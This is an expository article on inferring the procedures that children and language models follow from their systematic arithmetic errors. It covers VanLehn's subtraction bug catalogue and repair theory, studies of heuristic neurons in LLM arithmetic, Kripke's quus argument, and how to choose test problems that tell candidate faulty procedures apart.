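# Diagnosing neural network algorithms from their systematic error patterns

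## How psychologists read procedures from children's wrong answers

Error-pattern diagnosis is a way of inferring the procedure a person or machine follows from its wrong answers. Someone who consistently follows a faulty rule makes regular errors, which give information about the rule. Researchers in psychology and computing developed the method in the late 1970s and early 1980s by studying American schoolchildren who were learning to subtract. Others have since applied it to artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting very large numbers of internal settings, and especially to the language models behind chat assistants. Engineers don't write the steps such a model uses to add two long numbers, so its mistakes are useful evidence of those steps and are easy to collect. The main dispute is whether the mistakes come from one general algorithm with a flaw or from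 many narrow rules of thumb that together usually produce the right answer.

### One missing step

In the column subtraction that American schools teach, the pupil writes one number beneath the other and works from right to left, subtracting the bottom digit of each column from the top one. If the top digit is too small, the pupil borrows, which means taking one from the next top digit to the left and adding ten to the current one. In 315 − 117, the units column is 5 − 7, so the pupil borrows from the tens column, changing its 1 to 0, and works out 15 − 7 = 8. The tens column is now 0 − 1, so the pupil borrows from the hundreds column, changing its 3 to 2, and works out 10 − 1 = 9. The hundreds column is then 2 − 1 = 1, and the answer is 198.

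Borrowing from a zero is harder. In 305 − 117, the pupil again has to borrow for the units column, but the tens digit is 0. They have to reduce the 3 to 2, change the 0 to 9, and then add ten to the 5. From right to left, the columns give 8, 8 and 1, so the answer is 188.

VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, reproduces the work of a pupil who answers 183 − 95 and 702 − 11 correctly but writes 78 for 306 − 138, 1087 for 3005 − 28 and 4873 for 7002 − 239. A teacher would probably say, correctly, that the child has not mastered borrowing from zero. That diagnosis can be tested, since it predicts that the child will get 305 − 117 wrong and 315 − 117 right. VanLehn's diagnosis is more specific. The child follows the correct procedure but omits the step that changes the zero to a nine. On 305 − 117 the child therefore skips the zero, reduces the 3 to 2 and gets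 8 in the units column. The tens column still has a 0, so the child borrows from the hundreds digit again, reducing it to 1. The tens column then gives 9 and the hundreds column 0, so the predicted answer is 98.

This fault, called Borrow-Across-Zero, is an example of a *procedural bug* (or just bug), a small, precisely stated change to a correct procedure that produces the same kind of wrong answer wherever it applies. It improves on the teacher's description by explaining the exact digits the child wrote. Many faults would make a child miss 305 − 117, but very few would produce 98, and fewer still would also produce 1087 and 4873 on the other two problems.

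The table shows the answers that six of the most common subtraction bugs produce on the same two items (test problems). The last column shows how many test papers in VanLehn's data matched only that bug.

| Procedure | What the pupil does | 305 − 117 | 315 − 117 | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | | 188 | 198 | |
| Smaller-From-Larger | takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 212 | 202 | 103 |
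| Stops-Borrow-At-Zero | adds the ten, but takes nothing if the next digit is zero | 198 | 198 | 34 |
| Borrow-Across-Zero | skips a zero and takes one from the digit beyond it | 98 | 198 | 13 |
| Borrow-From-Zero | changes the zero to nine, but takes nothing further left | 288 | 198 | 10 |
| Borrow-No-Decrement | adds the ten and never takes anything | 298 | 208 | 10 |
| Always-Borrow-Left | takes one from the leftmost digit, wherever the borrow starts | 98 | 108 | 6 |

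Two of the bugs give 98 on the first item, so that answer alone doesn't show which one a child has. The second item distinguishes them, because one bug gives 198 and the other gives 108.

Children also make mistakes that no procedure predicts. A pupil who knows how to subtract may write 7 − 3 = 5 once and never again. Such a one-time error in carrying out a procedure is called a *slip*. Experts make slips too, and VanLehn reports the usual view that slips come from noise in human information processing, while bugs reflect something the learner has missed or learned wrongly. Slips and bugs can be hard to tell apart on a written test. The pupil with the Borrow-Across-Zero bug ends the test with 34 − 14 = 24 and 251 − 47 = 244, although that bug predicts correct answers to both. These errors could be mistaken for slips, but they come from a second bug. When the top and bottom digits in a column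 are equal, as they are in the tens column of 251 − 47 after borrowing, the child copies the digit down instead of writing zero.

### BUGGY, DEBUGGY and the pupils they could not place

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton took the word "bug" from computer programming. They wrote the correct skill as an explicit program, made small changes to it, and checked which altered version reproduced a child's answers. Each version is a *candidate procedure*, the term later sections use for an explicit algorithm, correct or faulty, that predicts an answer for every problem. Their system, BUGGY, also came as a game in which student teachers practised diagnosing an imaginary pupil's errors. By 1978 they had used the system to diagnose 1,300 schoolchildren from a store of 20,000 test items.

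Burton then automated the analysis in a program called DEBUGGY. It combined known bugs from a database into sets and looked for a set whose answers matched the child's paper, allowing for some slips. Combining bugs is not trivial, because two bugs in the same procedure can interact and produce answers that neither would produce alone. DEBUGGY could not invent new bugs, so VanLehn and two other analysts used it to filter out the papers it could explain and went through the rest by hand. Whenever they saw even a hint of a new regularity, they wrote it up as a precise procedure and added it to the database so that DEBUGGY would catch any later case.

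Psychologists often prefer to time their subjects, but *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* (VanLehn, 1985) points out that children who forget a fact such as 5 + 7 = 12 stop and count, so their pauses mostly show which facts they know. Their errors are a better guide to the procedure they are following. Written subtraction is a good subject for this kind of study because it means so little to most pupils that few outside associations affect their work, which VanLehn considers bad for teachers but useful to psychologists.

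By 1983 the analysts had observed 76 different subtraction bugs. A 1980 count was higher, at 89, because it included some combinations as separate bugs. Other teams found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers. DEBUGGY found a bug or set of bugs in 375 of the 1,147 papers in VanLehn's main body of data. Smaller-From-Larger alone accounted for 103 of those, while 99 of the 134 distinct bug sets appeared only once. A set of bugs assembled to fit one child's paper deserves more suspicion than one that fits a hundred papers, because a large enough database will contain some combination that comes close to matching almost any child's answers.

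The larger of the two groups in these data had 1,013 papers. DEBUGGY classed 10 per cent of them as free of errors, 20 per cent as showing only slips and 34 per cent as showing bugs. It could not analyse the remaining third or so. VanLehn's main explanation is that these children made too many slips for the program to detect any underlying bugs.

VanLehn could partly check this on the smaller group, in which 67 third-graders, about eight years old, took two tests on consecutive days with no teaching in between. Each problem on one test had a close twin on the other, so if a child got one right and the other wrong, the analysts could reasonably guess that the error was a careless slip. DEBUGGY had no way to make this comparison. It failed to explain 44 of the 134 papers, while analysis by hand left only 11 unexplained. Many of the newly explained papers were classed as slips, a category that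 rose from 41 to 61, and another 14 showed children changing bugs partway through the test. So most of what had looked like disorder did have a structure, which could be seen with enough repeated items. VanLehn concedes that his hope of finding the bugs his theory predicted could have biased the hand analysis, but not the program's. He therefore used DEBUGGY's diagnoses to decide what counted as an occurrence of a bug, even though the program missed more.

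The database was also incomplete. When it held 103 bugs, the three analysts had studied the tests thoroughly and were confident that few bugs remained to be found. VanLehn then built Sierra, a program that simulates a pupil learning from a sequence of lessons, and added 44 bugs to the database so that DEBUGGY could describe Sierra's output. A second analysis of the children's tests found six of these new bugs, two of them seven times each, which the analysts had missed the first time. Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students’ Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, later tried to avoid hand-made catalogues by inferring the faulty procedure directly from a pupil's answers.

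### Why these mistakes and not others

A catalogue of bugs doesn't explain where they come from, and nobody teaches children to skip zeros. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) proposed that children invent the bugs themselves when an incomplete procedure gets them stuck.

The theory starts with a correct procedure, written as a set of rules, and deletes one rule. Suppose the missing rule tells the pupil to borrow when the top digit is too small. At 5 − 7, the pupil tries to subtract as usual and can't, which Brown and VanLehn call an *impasse*. A computer program would halt there, but a child usually does something to keep going, called a *repair*. The child might skip the column and leave a blank, or give up on the whole problem. Turning the column upside down and working out 7 − 5 produces Smaller-From-Larger, the most common bug. A child who falls back on counting may reason that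 taking seven apples from five leaves none, and write zero.

The theory also rules out any repair that would immediately make something on the page look wrong to the pupil, such as a blank in the middle of an answer or two digits in one column. The pupil's sense that something looks wrong is called a *critic*.

The filter keeps the theory from predicting too much. A generator that produced every conceivable procedure would reproduce every observed bug and explain nothing. Brown and VanLehn therefore also counted it as a failure if the theory generated a *star bug*, a fault so absurd that experienced diagnosticians agree no child will ever show it. (Linguists put a star in front of sentences that no native speaker would say.) One star bug is to borrow correctly from zeros but fail to borrow from any other digit, which would mean the child had learned the hard special case and lost the easy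 general one.

Some star bugs are informative because they are consistent with the lessons children receive. VanLehn notes that every subtraction curriculum he knows introduces borrowing on two-column problems, where the digit to reduce is always the adjacent digit, the leftmost digit and the tens digit at once. Some children settle on "leftmost", which produces the bug Always-Borrow-Left. Nobody has seen a child settle on "tens digit", a star bug that would mean reducing the tens column even when the borrow starts in the hundreds. A good theory of learning should explain this difference, which a list of observed bugs would not reveal. However, star bugs rest on expert opinion, and VanLehn grants that they are less objective than ordinary data.

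Repair theory's rules generated 33 procedures. The researchers had seen 16 of them in children by September 1979 and 21 by December, as more tests came in. Of the other 12, one was correct subtraction, one was a star bug and ten had not yet turned up. The rising count is decent evidence for the theory, because the predictions came before the sightings. But the 21 bugs were less than a quarter of the 89 then known.

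Brown and VanLehn found that they could raise the number of real bugs their theory generated to 43 by adding nine conditions for triggering an impasse, chosen to fit the data. They left these conditions out, arguing that a theory with so much freedom could fit anything. VanLehn makes the same complaint about a rival model by Richard Young and Tim O'Shea, who reproduced errors such as 0 − 4 = 4 by adding a special rule for each pattern. Young and O'Shea explained these rules by suggesting that children learn from addition that a zero leaves the other number unchanged, and carry the habit over to subtraction. VanLehn finds this plausible but objects that it does not say why children carry over the rules about zero and none of the other addition rules. He concludes that the model only restates the errors, and that the explanation comes from the theorist.

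His later theory, built into Sierra, derives procedures from the lessons children receive. It predicted 49 bugs, of which 25 were real, and missed 51 of the 76 observed. He considers such figures nearly meaningless on their own and useful mainly for comparing theories on the same data. His theory predicted 25 of the observed bugs, compared with 12 for the original repair theory and 10 for Young and O'Shea's.

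The 1985 report raises the general worry that if a theorist may write whatever program is needed to reproduce a behaviour, a good match may reflect how the program was written and tell us little about the mind that is supposed to run it. The same objection applies to anyone who fits a faulty algorithm to a set of wrong answers, whether a person or a machine produced them.

### Bugs that do not stay put

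Children's bugs come and go, often within days and without any teaching in between, whereas a bug in a computer program stays until somebody removes it. One bug may also replace another, which VanLehn calls *bug migration*. Brown and VanLehn write that they first reacted to signs of it with "shock and disbelief", and that their programming metaphor had blinded them.

A chapter by VanLehn on repair theory describes a third-grader who switched from one wrong procedure to another between two consecutive problems. The child correctly solved the first four items of a test, which required ordinary borrowing at most. The fifth and sixth both required a borrow from zero. On the fifth, the child crossed out the zero, took nothing from any column, and carried on, as a pupil with the bug Stops-Borrow-At-Zero would. On the sixth, the child went back to the units column and subtracted the smaller digit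 from the larger. If the test were scored against any single bug, one of these two answers would look like a slip.

Repair theory attributes this to a gap in the child's knowledge of the procedure, which lacks the part for borrowing from zero. On this view, the child reaches the same impasse both times but repairs it differently, so the bug changes while the gap remains. The theory also implies that children should migrate only between bugs that are different repairs of the same impasse. Stops-Borrow-At-Zero and Borrow-Across-Zero are such a pair, and the researchers saw children move between them in both directions.

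The two-day experiment measured this instability, and the results count against the original idea of a bug. Of the 67 children, 35 made no errors or only slips. Only three had the same bugs on both days. Another 12 reached the same impasses both times but repaired them in different ways, as the theory allows. However, 13 showed an impasse on one day that was absent on the other, which the theory does not explain, since a gap in a child's knowledge should not close overnight without a lesson. Four could not be analysed. The samples are so small that the exact proportions matter little, but a single twenty-item test would not have shown that so many of these children would answer differently the next day.

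VanLehn insists that bugs are only a notation for systematic errors and do not explain them. The label Borrow-Across-Zero summarizes a page of a child's wrong answers and predicts the child's answers to new problems, but it does not establish that the child's head contains a subtraction program with one line missing. Brown and VanLehn describe their own catalogue of bugs as ad hoc by design, because they wrote it in the most open-ended and powerful language they could find.

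### The new subjects

A language model is a neural network that takes text and estimates which *token*, or piece of text, is likely to come next. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a number may be one token, several groups of digits, or a string of single digits. To choose each token, the network runs once through a fixed series of calculations, called a *forward pass*. It then adds the token to the text and runs again. If a model answers an addition problem immediately, it must do all the work in the forward passes that produce the answer's tokens. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, later passes can use what earlier ones wrote, much as a pupil uses the small crossed-out digits above a column. Many current models write long chains of thought before they answer, and the same model may make different errors with and without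 them.

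## What a flawed algorithm and a collection of heuristics each predict

A child who subtracts on paper was taught a procedure, so it makes sense to search the child's answers for a faulty version of it. A language model had no such lessons, and what it learned from text may not be a procedure for subtraction at all. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rule-based reasoning, which works on problems of any length, from case-based reasoning, which relies on similar problems in the training text. For interpreting error patterns, the useful version of this contrast is between one flawed algorithm and a collection of heuristics.

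### The two hypotheses

A problem x, such as 305 − 117, has a correct answer f(x). If the model uses a single algorithm with a bug b, it answers every problem x with f_b(x). It errs on exactly the problems where f_b(x) differs from f(x).

On the second hypothesis, the model has no general procedure. It has a *heuristic ensemble*, a set of narrow rules that each respond to some feature of the problem and raise or lower the scores of particular answers. Rule i has a condition c_i(x), which equals 1 if the problem fits it and 0 otherwise, and it adds v_i(r) votes to each possible answer r. The total for an answer is

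S(r, x) = Σ_i c_i(x) · v_i(r)

and the model gives the answer with the highest total.

A model might compute 226 − 68 = 158 using four rules, each worth one vote. The rules favour answers between 150 and 180, even answers, answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and answers with a 5 in the tens place. Only 158 gets all four votes. If the tens rule adds no vote, 158 ties with 168 and 178, and the model may well answer 168.

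An ensemble with a separate rule for every problem could reproduce any pattern of answers, including Borrow-Across-Zero. The second hypothesis therefore predicts something specific only if there are far fewer rules than problems and no single rule settles the answer. Likewise, an algorithm with enough special cases becomes a list of rules. The two hypotheses therefore differ in degree, depending on how short a description can capture what the model does.

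### Where the errors fall and what they look like

*Learning to Execute* (2014), an early study of a neural network that predicted the output of computer programs, describes a faulty way the network could add. It could memorize the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers, then split longer numbers into two-digit blocks and add block by block. Suppose it also drops any carry between blocks. For 1267 + 3458, it adds 12 + 34 = 46 and 67 + 58 = 125, drops the 1 from 125, and answers 4625 instead of 4725.

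This procedure fails exactly when some block other than the leftmost sums to 100 or more. If the digits are evenly distributed, 49.5 per cent of block pairs reach 100, so the procedure would get about half of four-digit sums wrong, three-quarters of six-digit sums and 87 per cent of eight-digit ones. Every wrong answer would be too small by 100, by 10,000, or by some sum of such amounts. Rewording the problem as "What is 1267 plus 3458?" would not change the answer, provided the model picks out the same two numbers.

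An ensemble fails when a wrong answer gets more votes than the right one. The votes come from many unrelated rules, so the failures need not correlate with carries, zeros or other familiar features of the problem. For example, the model may get 226 − 68 wrong and 227 − 68 right. Its wrong answers should satisfy most of the same rules as the right answer, so they should tend to have about the right size or the right last digit. But errors like these are weak evidence for an ensemble, because the block procedure also gets most of the digits right.

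Changing the size of the numbers should be more revealing. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum in the millions, so an ensemble's accuracy should fall, perhaps erratically, outside the sizes that were common in training. Rewording the problem should also lower its accuracy if its rules respond to wording, but they may not. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a core of heuristic neurons that Llama models use for symbolic sums, word problems and code alike.

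In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested predictions like these on twelve models, all since superseded. They argued that a system with a real algorithm for addition should never become more accurate as the numbers get longer, should do equally well on A + B and B + A, and should cope when arbitrary symbols replace the digits. They found failures on all three counts. Accuracy often dipped at four to six digits and recovered at eight to ten. Some of the smaller Llama and Qwen models got only one of A + B and B + A right for about a fifth of 50,000 pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8 per cent on ordinary digits to as low as 7.5 per cent on symbols.

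Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of following rules. Their results are good evidence that the models don't use one correct algorithm, but weaker evidence that they don't use a flawed one. A flawed algorithm that sometimes shifts the second number one place to the left will also treat A + B and B + A differently. Unfamiliar symbols add a translation step, which can fail whatever method the model uses to add.

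The dip and recovery might also occur because the model uses different algorithms at different lengths. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests this for Google's Gemini Pro, whose accuracy on plain addition fitted the study's formula only when the prompt forced it to use a specific digit-by-digit method. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examines how a small model, Gemma-2-2b, adds numbers of different lengths, and reports that the model has not learned a general algorithm.

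### Looking for the heuristics inside the model

The best evidence that real models do something like voting comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). It tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without extra arithmetic training. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four operations with operands from 0 to 300. Each operand and answer had to be a single token, which limited answers to a maximum of 1,000 in the Llama models and 520 in the other two. The models therefore had to produce each whole answer in one forward pass, with no written working.

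Each layer of these networks has attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and a block of neurons, units that each output a number called an activation. To find the parts that matter, Nikankin and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran the model on 226 − 68, but replaced one part's activations with its activations from another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the part was involved in the calculation. They used 100 problems per operation, all of which the model answered correctly.

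The parts they found form a *circuit*, a subset of the network that does the work for a particular task. A few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where blocks of neurons in the middle and late layers produce the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division in Llama3-8B, while multiplication needed 20. The researchers then replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, and the circuit retained 96 per cent of the full model's performance. (The measure was the correct answer's score relative to the highest score, which stands in for accuracy.)

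In the later layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough for each arithmetic operation, making 3,200 neurons per operation. About 45 per cent of each operation's neurons were unique to it. Many neurons had a recognizable activation pattern. One was most active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to results with a 6 in the tens place, to operands with a certain remainder on division by 5, or to two equal operands. Some neurons that responded to only one operand did not directly raise the scores of sensible answers, and seemed to pass information to later layers.

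A program compared the problems that most activated each neuron with the problems that fit each pattern, and counted an overlap of more than 60 per cent as a match. It matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons to at least one heuristic. This figure is not very impressive on its own, because the catalogue held ranges of several lengths, remainders for eleven divisors and many digit patterns, and a neuron could match several of them. With so many candidates, at least one will often fit, as with a large database of children's bugs.

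The experiments that switched neurons off are more convincing. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on problems that fitted it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and fell less on other problems. Voting predicts this partial loss, since the remaining heuristics still favour the right answer. In another experiment, the researchers predicted from the problem alone which neurons should matter. Disabling those neurons reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons for unrelated heuristics.

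Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia through its training, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The heuristics built up gradually, and at every stage, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. On their project page, they take this as evidence that a separate algorithm is unlikely.

The heuristics explain much less about the model's mistakes than about its correct answers. Llama3-8B got 97 per cent of additions right, 96 per cent of subtractions, 92 per cent of divisions and 84 per cent of multiplications. The researchers took 50 problems it had answered correctly and 50 it had answered incorrectly, and tested two explanations for the failures. One was that too few heuristics applied to the failed problems, but more neurons applied to them on average. The other was that the heuristics gave the right answer too little support, and the total support was lower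 for the failed problems, but only slightly.

This account of failure is limited because the comparison covers only the support for the correct answer, while the model's output also depends on the support for competing answers. It does not predict that the model will write 168 instead of 158, as a candidate procedure would have to. The circuit also comes entirely from problems the models got right, so the analysis could have missed a mechanism that operates only when they go wrong. The results also might not apply to models that read numbers one digit at a time, a possibility the researchers raise because the methods people use depend on separating the digits.

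The heuristics may also be parts of a more orderly process. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found groups of neurons in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 that separately handle the units, tens and hundreds of an answer. While a model worked on 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replaced the activations of its units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The model then tended to answer 573, which combines the old hundreds and tens with the new units digit. In Llama3-8B, swapping the units group produced the predicted answer in 51 per cent of additions, compared with 33 per cent for the tens group and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds group.

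Some of these neurons look like Nikankin's heuristics. One that responds to results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds group and could equally be detecting a 9 in the hundreds place. Another that responds to even results belongs to the units group. Baeumel and colleagues looked at only a small sample of neurons, so they offer this as a possibility. If they are right, some of the apparently unrelated rules are steps in a digit-by-digit method, though an incomplete one, because the carries seem to come from somewhere else. When the new units digit should have come with a carry, the model mostly changed the units and left the tens unchanged.

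### From clustered errors to an algorithm

Somebody who has only the answers, and can't look inside, might reason as follows:

1. The model's errors cluster on problems that share some feature.
2. A certain faulty algorithm would produce errors on exactly those problems.
3. A heuristic ensemble would not.
4. So the model is running the faulty algorithm.

Counting can show whether errors cluster, although anyone who tries enough features after seeing the errors will find one that seems to fit. As VanLehn warned, it is usually easy to come up with an algorithm that errs where the observed errors occur. It is harder to show that a collection of heuristics would not produce the same clusters, because if one heuristic outweighs the others, the errors will fall wherever that heuristic is wrong and will be as systematic as those caused by a child's bug.

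*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) describes what may be such a case. Language models write a sum from left to right, but carries travel from right to left. To write the first digit of 147 + 255 = 402, a model has to anticipate that 7 + 5 produces a carry, which raises the middle column's sum from 9 to 10 and produces a second carry. The paper proposes that models look only one column ahead. If the digits in that column sum to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they sum to 10 or more, there is one. If they sum to 9, the rule doesn't determine whether there is a carry, and the model picks at random.

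They calculate that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time. Two small models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, scored between 94.6 and 98.0 per cent, depending on whether the prompt included a worked example. The match is less exact than it looks because the calculation treats all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. The most common sum, 9, comes from 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. If the digits were evenly distributed, the rule would be right 95 per cent of the time.

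The pattern of failures is better evidence. The researchers wrote five sets of 100 problems with different arrangements of carries, and the models had trouble with the first digit only in the two sets where the middle digits summed to 9. A carry arrived from the units in only one of those two sets. The rule also predicts that adding more numbers at once will be harder, because the possible carries are larger and more column sums become ambiguous. Both models' accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as predicted.

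Baeumel and colleagues call this rule a heuristic, but they also write it as a formula that covers every addition problem. By the definitions above, it is as much a flawed algorithm as a heuristic, though it includes a random choice. Which name is better depends on whether the model applies one rule everywhere or has many narrow rules that happen to agree. Researchers cannot determine this from the errors alone and would need to examine the model's internals.

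Scattered errors also do not imply that a model uses heuristics, because a correct algorithm with some noise could produce them too. The table shows the four combinations.

| What the model runs | Why it goes wrong | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | The procedure has a bug | Systematic | Skips every zero when borrowing |
| One algorithm | Noise disturbs a sound procedure | Scattered | Now and then loses a carry |
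| Heuristic ensemble | One heuristic outweighs the rest | Systematic | Judges every carry from the next column alone |
| Heuristic ensemble | Many small votes nearly tie | Scattered | Answers 168 to 226 − 68, but gets 227 − 68 right |

Real errors can follow a pattern in where they occur but still be random in when they occur. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that leading models often carry when a column sums to 9 or fail to carry when it sums to 10, and that each such column seems to go wrong independently with a fixed probability.

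Clustered errors are therefore evidence for an algorithm only to the extent that collections of heuristics produce them less often. The exact wrong answers are more informative, as they were for Borrow-Across-Zero. Even so, they can favour a procedure only over the alternatives that someone has thought of.

### Why no set of answers is enough

The philosopher Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, gave a general form of this problem in 1982. In his example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different function, *quus*, which equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise equals 5. Every sum they had done before fits both functions, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer rather than 5.

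*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this argument to language models. A model's training examples and its answers on a test of any length are a finite history of use, so infinitely many rules fit them but give different answers to the next problem. This is also true of wrong answers. No test on numbers of up to ten digits could distinguish Borrow-Across-Zero from a rule that behaves the same way up to that length and differently beyond it.

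Barman and colleagues consider several replies to the sceptic. One is that the model has a disposition to add, which covers problems it has never met. But the sceptic can ask what shows that the disposition is to add rather than to "quadd". Another is that a learner given ever more examples will eventually settle on the right rule, but this assumes that the meaning of the terms stays constant, which is the point in dispute. Kripke's own answer was that a community keeps its speakers to a rule by correcting them. Barman and colleagues object that a model taking a test faces only a fixed record of past judgements, and that a community's practice determines which answers are correct but does not show what produces them.

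In their experiments, accuracy fell sharply when sums were slightly longer than those used in training. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, on sums of up to 20 digits. It got 76 per cent of such sums right, but none with 21 to 24 digits. The larger Lucie-7B, trained on up to 30 digits, got 98.6 per cent right within that range, 13.6 per cent with one or two extra digits, and 2.3 per cent with three or four.

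This collapse looks like quus, but it is separate from Kripke's sceptical argument, which would be just as troublesome if the models added perfectly at every length and which applies equally to people. The collapse is an empirical finding with more than one possible explanation. The paper acknowledges that a longer sum tests both whether a model can represent longer numbers and whether it can add them.

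In another experiment, closer to the practical problem of diagnosis, they gave models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to write out every step. On 100 five-digit problems, Qwen3-32B got 90 sums right but wrote the correct sequence of steps for only 24 of them. The other 66 answers could have come from a different method, or from the right method with a mistake in the written steps. A correct sum was therefore poor evidence that the model had followed the rule.

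Investigators narrow the choice by making assumptions that the answers alone don't supply. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025), which also starts from quus, proposes using symmetries to decide how a function on short lists should extend to longer ones. Addition has a suitable symmetry, because if both numbers get a zero on the end, so does the answer. Since 6 + 5 = 11, 60 + 50 must be 110, whereas quus gives 5. (Swapping the two numbers doesn't distinguish the rules, because quus also gives the same answer in either order.) An investigator can test whether the model respects the symmetry over a wide range of lengths. It remains open to doubt whether the model does so at all lengths, but the investigator can reasonably prefer a rule that treats all columns alike to one with an unexplained exception at 57.

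Knowing how a model was built also helps. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B a label for each digit's column, its accuracy rose from zero to 73 per cent on numbers one or two digits longer than those in training, and to 34 per cent on numbers three or four digits longer. The labels make it easier for the network to treat the same column in the same way, which makes some ways of extending its training examples more likely than others, but they contain no instructions for carrying.

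A researcher can also make a narrower diagnosis by comparing a few explicit procedures over a stated range of problems, without having to identify what the model would do with every possible number. The most useful problems for this comparison are the ones on which the procedures give different answers.

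## Listing candidate procedures and choosing problems that separate them

### Writing faults as code

To compare procedures, an investigator first needs a list of them, each exact enough to run as a program. Investigators usually build the list by deleting a step of the correct procedure, which produces bugs such as Borrow-Across-Zero and Borrow-No-Decrement, or by changing a step, which produces Smaller-From-Larger.

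Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, represented arithmetic as a network of small procedures that call one another, such as finding the difference in a column. They stored an average of two or three faulty versions of each, and their program could swap in any of them and work out the resulting answers. A fault in one small procedure affects every skill that uses it. One boy, whose teacher thought his errors were random, wrote down the carry digit of a column's total and dropped the units digit. In a word problem he added 2975 and 1828 and got 3191, because he wrote 1 for both 5 + 8 = 13 and 9 + 8 = 17. His teacher saw only the final answer and assumed he had trouble with word problems. He made the same error in multiplication, where 8 × 6 = 48 became 4.

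Altering a correct procedure to generate candidates can find a fault only if that procedure includes the step that goes wrong. Brown and colleagues give the example of a pupil who writes 9s and later misreads them as 7s. If the model of addition leaves out the step of copying down the problem, no change to it will reproduce that pupil's errors.

Pupils can also have several bugs at once, so the list has to include combinations. The 76 subtraction bugs that VanLehn counted form 2,850 pairs and 70,300 triples. *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson, 1989) describes the simplest search, which tries every bug alone, then every pair, then every triple. This always works if the library covers the pupil's errors, but it is slow. DEBUGGY saved time by using the types of error in the pupil's answers to choose which bugs to try. Some combinations produce the same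 answers as one of their bugs alone. For example, a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger never borrows, so also having Borrow-Across-Zero would not change their answers, and no subtraction problem could show whether they had it.

Modern libraries cover much more than subtraction. *MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) implements 101 documented faulty procedures, or malrules, as Python programs. The malrules are drawn from 67 education sources and cover topics from whole-number arithmetic to early algebra. Each comes with the correct procedure and a problem generator. The generators use 498 templates, including word problems, and can produce over a million different problems. They also ensure that the malrule can operate on each problem. For borrowing bugs, they choose the numbers digit by digit to force a borrow in a particular column. For example, a pupil who borrows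 without taking anything from the next column answers 408 − 384 with 124 instead of 24.

Chen and colleagues used the library to test whether language models could diagnose a pupil from a single mistake. They tested nine open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, all well behind the best current models. In one example, a pupil works out √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13, apparently by taking the root of each term and adding. The model then has to predict what the same pupil would give as the distance from the start after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The correct prediction is 11. When the two problems came from different templates, the models predicted the pupil's answer correctly 40.5 per cent of the time, or 46.5 per cent when they were also given the pupil's working. The models themselves solved 65.7 per cent of the library's problems.

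Chen and colleagues attribute this gap partly to training, which gives models far more practice with correct procedures than with faulty ones. The test may also contribute, because several procedures can produce the same wrong answer, such as 98 for 305 − 117. The generators ensure that a malrule shows up in the answer, but another malrule may produce the same answer.

### Problems that separate the candidates

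A *discriminating item* is a problem on which rival candidate procedures give different answers. For example, the correct procedure, Smaller-From-Larger and Borrow-Across-Zero give three different answers to 305 − 117. But the correct procedure and Borrow-Across-Zero both give 198 for 315 − 117, which has no zero to skip, so a test could include fifty problems like it without detecting a child who uses Borrow-Across-Zero.

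With a longer list, an investigator can group the candidates by the answers they give. If p_a is the combined probability of all the candidates that give answer a, and nobody makes slips, the item is expected to provide

H = −Σ_a p_a log₂ p_a

bits of information. Take the correct procedure and the six common bugs in the earlier table, and treat them as equally likely. Picking one out of seven requires log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. The item 305 − 117 provides 2.5 bits, because only Borrow-Across-Zero and Always-Borrow-Left share an answer. The item 315 − 117 provides 1.7 bits, because four of the seven procedures give 198.

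A longer problem can separate all seven procedures. The correct answer to 5304 − 1127 is 4177, while Smaller-From-Larger gives 4223, Stops-Borrow-At-Zero gives 4187, Borrow-Across-Zero gives 4087, Borrow-From-Zero gives 4277, Borrow-No-Decrement gives 4287, and Always-Borrow-Left gives 2287. Several of these answers differ by only one digit, so a single slip could turn one into another. A good test therefore needs more than one such problem.

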